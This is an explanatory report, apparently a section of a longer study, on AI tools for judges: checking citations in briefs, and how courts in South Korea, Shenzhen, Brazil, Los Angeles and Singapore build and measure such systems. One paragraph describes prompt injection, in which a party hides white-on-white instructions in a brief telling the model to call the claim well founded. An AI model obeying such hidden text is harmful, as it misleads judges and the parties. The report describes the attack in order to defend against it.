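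Checking only the case number has two weaknesses. A real precedent with a mistyped digit can look invented, which is why judges hesitate to accuse anyone. An invented number can also match a real but unrelated lawsuit, because courts number their cases in sequence. Comparing the court and the decision date as well would resolve most of these problems. For example, if a brief cites a Supreme Court ruling from May 2019 but the number belongs to a case that ended in 2021, the citation contains an error.

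The most useful improvement would be to run the check when a party files the brief. Litigants file most civil cases electronically, so the filing system could extract every case number, look it up in seconds and warn the sender of any it can't find before the judge sees the brief. This would add almost no work for honest litigants. It would also help people without lawyers, who aren't subject to professional discipline. A party who ignored the warning would struggle to call the citation an innocent mistake.

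No such check would have caught the error in Ulsan, where the precedent was real. In the survey, 159 judges had seen "false" precedents as distinct from nonexistent ones, which presumably means real rulings with invented or distorted content. The European Court of Human Rights has seen the same mixture. In November 2026 it barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants for two years, the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026) reported in *Вигадані ШІ рішення коштували адвокату права виступати в ЄСПЛ*. Her AI-assisted submission cited nonexistent cases, nonexistent paragraphs of real judgments, and real rulings that contradicted her argument. The court found that a quick search of its database would have exposed many of the errors, though not all.

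### How a retrieval system could check the content

Suppose a landlord's brief cites a Supreme Court ruling for the claim that a landlord may deduct the cost of repairing ordinary wear. The software would take the claim and the case number from the brief, fetch the ruling, and search only within it for the passages closest to the claim. A language model would classify the ruling as supporting the claim, contradicting it or not addressing it. The judge would see the claim next to those passages, which might concern only unpaid rent.

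The search is easier than in the pilot's current task, which is to find the right precedent among a very large number of documents. Here the brief names the document, so the software only has to find the right paragraph. Comparing that paragraph with the brief is still difficult. In the test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, the best model caught 84% of planted errors, but more than half of its warnings were wrong.

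A checker that poor could still save time. Suppose 30 of 1,000 citations misdescribe their source. The software catches 25 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 970 accurate ones, or about 49. The judge then reads 74 passages instead of 1,000 and finds 25 of the 30 errors, even though two-thirds of the warnings are false. The five missed errors are a problem mainly if the judge assumes that unflagged citations are accurate, so the judge should still read any precedent the result depends on, whether or not the software flags it.

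The software could also search for unfavorable rulings that the brief leaves out, or warn when the Supreme Court has overruled a precedent the brief cites. Both would depend on the wider search that judges have complained about.

### Does the pilot do any of this?

Nothing published about the pilot mentions a function for checking the citations in a party's filing, and the pilot doesn't read filings. The case-number check is a separate function on the public portal.

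A judge could try to check a cited precedent by entering the case number or the party's claim into the pilot. If the ruling appears, the judge can open it and compare it with the filing, which is quicker than searching from scratch. Failure to find the ruling proves little, because it may be missing from the collection or the search may have failed. Entering the claim is riskier than entering the case number, because the answer can repeat a party's misstatement of the law.

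None of the published functions checks the citations in briefs. The planned checks on drafts apply to the judge's own text, although the same software could probably check briefs too. The later phases would supply most of what a proper checker needs, since the project plan that 최 described also makes briefs searchable, and software that can summarise a brief can also list its citations.

The NCA therefore has a working method for dealing with nonexistent case numbers that doesn't use the trial-support AI, but it has not announced a tool for misdescribed precedents. Building one within the project would make sense because the courts hold both the rulings and the filings on their own network, so no brief would have to leave it. It would also be a safer use of AI than the planned "law clerk" memos, since the judge could check each warning by reading one passage.

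## How do courts in other countries give judges AI?

The first phase of South Korea's system covers only legal research. Courts in China and Brazil already use language models to read case files and draft parts of rulings, and a court in Los Angeles is testing a product that can do the same. These courts made different choices about who builds the software and whose model writes the drafts, so they are useful comparisons for evaluating the NCA's decision to pay for its own platform.

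### Who builds the tools, and on whose models

The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in southern China came closest to the Korean approach. It began its project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and launched the system on 28 June 2024, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). The company took a leading Chinese language model of the time and trained it further on about two trillion Chinese characters of statutes, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions. The developers have since updated the base model several times.

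The court also released 11 judges to work on the project full time. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the system from the start, compared them to product managers at a technology company. The judges made sure each function fitted judges' daily work. The NCA does not appear to have lent the KT consortium nearly as many judges, which may matter more than the difference between the two models.

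In Brazil, individual courts build their own tools. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT* (no relation to the Pakistani assistant), describe four that use generative AI:

- ASSIS, at Rio de Janeiro's state court
- Chat-JT, in the labour courts
- Logos, at the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for non-constitutional matters
- MARIA, at the Supreme Federal Court

Brazilian courts' AI is only loosely "court-built," since a court can own an application and still rely on outside companies or models. The Supreme Federal Court recruited companies for MARIA through a public call, according to the local news site Itabira Online. Macedo's University of Brasília dissertation lists dependence on foreign technology among the main problems with that court's AI.

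The Los Angeles County Superior Court bought an AI product from Learned Hand, an American company that sells only to courts. The product combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys have been testing it since February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. Neighbouring Riverside County pays $10,000 for a smaller test with seven attorneys.

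Singapore's courts have built some AI tools themselves, and have worked with the American legal AI company Harvey on an assistant for people with small claims. A central office runs the country's pilots, including those of the in-house tools. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts* reports that even 50 years of Singapore's case law seemed too small a collection to train a robust model. That is a good argument against training a model from scratch, but not against KT's method, because adapting an existing model takes much less text.

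Switzerland's Chat-TF software replaces the names in a judge's query, sends the query to a commercial chatbot and puts the names back into the answer, according to the *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) by CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice. This is cheap and gives judges a strong model, but, as with court records, removing names doesn't fully protect people.

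### How close the tools come to writing a ruling

The Shenzhen system reads the complaint, the defence and the evidence. It summarises the facts, lists the disputed issues and suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court considers most useful for junior judges. Its main function is to write the reasoning section of the judgment. In 2026 the court added an agent that plans its own steps and answers questions about the case file. Shenzhen therefore already has most of what the NCA plans for its later phases.

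Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges and the model work in a fixed order: the judge decides the case, the model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. In a deposit dispute, for example, the judge would decide that the landlord may keep 3 million won, then ask the model to write the reasons. This order avoids the problem with the Korean guidebook's example, in which the AI derives a conclusion before the judge has reached one.

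Judges who write out their own reasons sometimes find that the reasons don't hold up, and change their minds. A model that produces a tidy argument for any decision removes that check. Liu calls this an "echo" of the judge's bias, but told Yicai that it is still a hypothesis without enough evidence. A court could restore some of the check by having the model also write the best case for the losing side.

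In a Los Angeles pilot, the AI can analyse a case before the judge does. Judges upload the case materials, and the software organises the record, does research and drafts text suited to the type of motion, with links back to the file, according to a press release from Learned Hand. The judges use it partly to draft tentative rulings, which California judges often publish before a hearing so that the parties can respond. One Los Angeles judge told the news site CalMatters that courts might find it hard to move away from the AI's first analysis. The judge was talking about using the AI on petitions over racial bias in criminal cases. The contract permits this use, but the court says it has not begun.

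Tentative rulings give the parties a chance to correct mistakes, but the parties may not know that AI helped. The two California courts' policies require disclosure only when AI wrote the whole document, and both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the tests.

Brazil has the most explicit rules on drafting with AI. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most Brazilian courts, lets judges use AI to draft text but forbids them to ask it how to decide a case. A judge must review every draft, and courts must list their AI tools in a national register. Ferrari, a federal judge, helped write the resolution.

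The line between drafting and deciding is hard to enforce. ASSIS can draft a decision from the case file and past rulings. If a judge asks for a draft without stating the outcome, the model has to choose one, so the judge has in effect asked it what to decide. Requiring judges to enter the outcome first, as they do in Shenzhen, would make the line much easier to enforce.

Singapore sorts uses of AI by risk. Summarising and classifying documents are in the green zone, AI-assisted drafting is in the yellow zone, and predicting outcomes is in the red zone, which the courts avoid. On this scale, South Korea's planned case summaries would be green, its "law clerk" memos would probably be yellow, and its optional settlement forecasts would be red.

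Software that reads filings is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is mostly not a problem for legal search tools. A party can hide instructions in a brief, for example in white text on a white page, telling the model to describe the claim as well founded. In August 2026 a committee of Brazil's STJ (2026) discussed the CNJ's recommendations for preventing this, and heard that the court was already using its own AI machines to analyse the problem. South Korea will face the same problem as soon as its system reads briefs, and the internal network won't prevent it, because the briefs come from outside.

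### What the courts have measured

Only Shenzhen has published large-scale results for a generative system, and nearly all of them come from the court itself or from Chinese officials. The best-known figure, over 600,000, counts cases in which the system played some part, but doesn't show how large that part was. Shenzhen's courts handle over 700,000 cases a year, so this would be roughly four in ten cases over two years.

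By March 2025 the system had helped judges read 170,000 case files and draft 160,000 rulings and similar documents, according to a fact sheet from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025), which relies on mainland official sources. The system helped with almost as many drafts as case files, which suggests that drafting is a routine use.

The same fact sheet reports that the average case closed 38 days sooner and that the appeal rate fell by 24%. The appeal rate could have fallen because rulings improved, because more cases settled, or because well-written reasons persuaded losing parties that an appeal was hopeless.

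Each judge at the Shenzhen court handled 744 cases in 2025, according to Zheng's South China Morning Post article, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That was 249 more than in 2024, a 50% increase, and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. Courts across China closed 8.9% more cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report (2026), so the national trend explains only a small part of the Shenzhen increase.

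Shenzhen's figure for 2024 works out at 495, close to the provincial average of 483 for 2025. Unless the provincial average fell sharply between those years, something changed in Shenzhen that did not change elsewhere in Guangdong. The AI system is an obvious possible cause, but a surge of simple cases would have the same effect. Judges who specialise in small loans told Liu that they had little use for the system because those cases need hardly any reasoning.

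In the first months, from July to September 2024, the courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than before, while the monthly number per judge rose from 33 to 49, or 48.5%, according to an article on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). Both increases can be right only if about 12% fewer judges were hearing these cases or if the two comparisons use different periods. The figure per judge therefore probably overstates the software's effect. A fairer test would give the system to some courts before others and compare the changes. China may have missed a good opportunity for such a test when 23 other courts tried the system before a planned national rollout.

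In Brazil, 33 of the 51 courts that answered a survey by the National Council of Justice (CNJ) had AI in operation, according to its *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). A companion report, *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), found 92 projects in regular use, or 58.6% of the total. IT staff filled in most of the courts' answers, so the survey is weak evidence of what judges think of the tools.

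The best-documented Brazilian results come from Athos, an older STJ system that groups similar appeals and does not write text. Ferrari and colleagues cite a University of Brasília case study that found that by mid-2021 more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts without reaching the STJ, and the federal government's appeals to the STJ had fallen by 11.2%. The pandemic disrupted courts in the same period, so these results can't all be attributed to Athos. The effect of Logos is even harder to isolate. In its management report for 2024–2025, the STJ lists Logos alongside 300 temporary judges and 193 new staff, all meant to reduce the same backlog.

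Court officials in Los Angeles say they evaluate the tool every quarter by the standards they apply to law clerks, but the court has published no results. A spokesperson said the tests use motions that judges have already decided. This is a sensible design because the court can compare the software's work with the real ruling at no risk to anyone. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May. Singapore does not appear to have published any measurements of its judges' tools.

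European courts are no further ahead. CEPEJ lists 176 digital tools for courts. It added 51 of them in 2025, and 33 of those support decisions in some way. Germany's StruKI project, for example, is meant to help process legal aid applications and prepare cost orders in mass litigation. CEPEJ found that countries had no systematic way to collect data on the effects of such tools. It reports that AI seems to make legal work faster, but that there is no evidence so far that it makes decisions fairer or more accurate.

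The randomised trial in Pakistan is therefore better evidence than anything from these larger systems. The NCA's silence about its pilot is poor practice, but it is normal internationally.

### A sandbox for the strongest models

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) argues that American courts should test the strongest commercial models before deciding what to use them for. It proposes a sandbox, a controlled environment that the judiciary runs itself. The courts would run the interface, manage logins and keep records of each test, while the models would stay on the companies' servers. Judges would start with public records only. They could ask several models the same question, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the answers with ordinary research or a known outcome.

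Much of the protection would come from the contract, which would forbid the companies to train on judges' questions, keep them or build profiles from them, and would require the companies to give notice of major changes to a model. Ho and Martin also want to limit the companies' ability to show judges a different product from everyone else's. Courts increasingly hear cases about AI companies, and a company should not be able to learn from a judge's questions how its own case is going.

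Two tests are good examples of what judges would learn. In one, Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, searched a file of 88,800 public comments on a federal rule and wrote a useful memo in 18 minutes. Its steps showed that it had read only the top ten results of each search, which a judge who saw only the memo would not have known. In the other, a model accepted a made-up holding in a question and reasoned from it.

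Ho and Martin consider a system on the courts' own machines the most ambitious option, and give South Korea as their example. They describe its model as specialised for sentencing, which confuses two projects, and put the cost at over $7 million, although the trial-support contract alone is worth about $10.4 million. Their main objection is that the courts' own machines can't run the strongest commercial models. That still applies, though they accept that the gap between those models and the ones courts can run seems to be closing.

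A sandbox would also be cheap. Stanford University runs one for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on models. Model costs per person would be higher for judges because they work with long documents. But even at $20 a month for each of South Korea's 3,150 judges, the models would cost about $760,000 a year, a little over a quarter of the average yearly cost of the KT contract.

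The Korean platform protects confidentiality better, because a court can inspect its own servers but mostly has to trust a foreign company's assurance that it deleted a judge's question. The platform also gives the courts control over changes to the model. If a party complains about an answer a year later, the NCA could in principle run the same version again, while a commercial model may no longer be available. A sandbox limited to public records also could not summarise the parties' briefs, the task that would probably help Korean judges most.

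South Korea could keep its internal system and still try commercial models. The NCA could run a small sandbox on published judgments and include the leading commercial models in a blind test of the trial-support AI. If the commercial models did only slightly better, the internal system's confidentiality would easily outweigh the difference. If they did far better with the same documents, the NCA would have a strong reason to make the consortium replace the model. Korean judges may already use commercial tools under the guidebook, so a sandbox would also bring some of that use under a proper contract.

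### Building or buying

| Court system | Who builds it, and whose model | What it reads | Closest it comes to a ruling | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | KT consortium; probably KT's own and adapted Llama models | Law and past rulings; case records planned | Legal research | None on accuracy or use |
| Shenzhen | Court and a Chinese company; adapted Chinese model | Case files and law | Drafts the reasoning after the judge decides | 50% more cases per judge in 2025 (the court) |
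| Brazil | Individual courts, some with companies; some foreign technology | Case files and past rulings | Drafts decisions | 92 projects in regular use (CNJ); no isolated effect for Logos |
| Los Angeles | Learned Hand; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Uploaded case materials | Helps draft tentative rulings | None |
| Singapore | Courts and outside companies; commercial models in part | Parties' filings | Summaries and comparisons of arguments | None |

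None of these courts built everything itself, and Los Angeles still has to decide which motions the software can be used for. In practice, the courts differ in where the data goes, who can change the model and how easily the court can stop using it. Los Angeles can drop its product after spending about $314,000. South Korea has much more at stake, but it signs a new contract each year, which gives it some chance to change its plans.

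The results can't show whether courts do better to build AI systems or buy them. Shenzhen's system, the only one with impressive numbers, is adapted to its court, but it also had 11 judges working on it full-time, and a court could lend judges to a commercial supplier too. For South Korea, assigning judges to work full-time on its system would probably be cheaper and more useful than changing suppliers.

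Differences in caseload weaken the comparison further. Brazilian judges each close over 2,000 cases a year, and Los Angeles receives about 2,000 filings a year for each of its nearly 600 judicial officers. South Korea has almost 2,200 filings per judge, but so many are quick matters that the figure can't be compared directly with Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge. A tool that saves ten minutes on a repetitive claim could help a Brazilian court a great deal but do little for a Korean panel with thousands of pages to read.

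Chinese and Korean law also differ in how judges use precedent. Liu told Yicai that the Shenzhen system rarely hallucinates when it looks up statutes, and that the task is easier because the reasoning in a Chinese judgment can't cite earlier cases. Korean judges depend on Supreme Court precedents, and in the Japanese bar exam study, language models got precedents wrong much more often than statutes. Shenzhen's experience is therefore poor evidence that a Korean system could draft reasoning as safely.

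Courts also mean different things when they say that the judge makes the final decision. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, argue that Chinese and common-law courts mean very different things by terms like "transparency" and "fairness" when they apply them to AI. Ferrari and colleagues, citing Lim and Akdemir, report that a national Chinese system called FaXin alerts supervisors when a judge departs from its recommendation, and that the record counts in the judge's performance review. China's top judge has warned against relying on algorithms, according to Caixin Global's *Two Sessions* (2026), but recording departures in this way gives judges a reason to follow the recommendations. Heavy use of such a system would therefore not show that judges find its answers good. Korean judges appear free to ignore the pilot, so their usage figures would be better evidence of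 its quality if the NCA published them.
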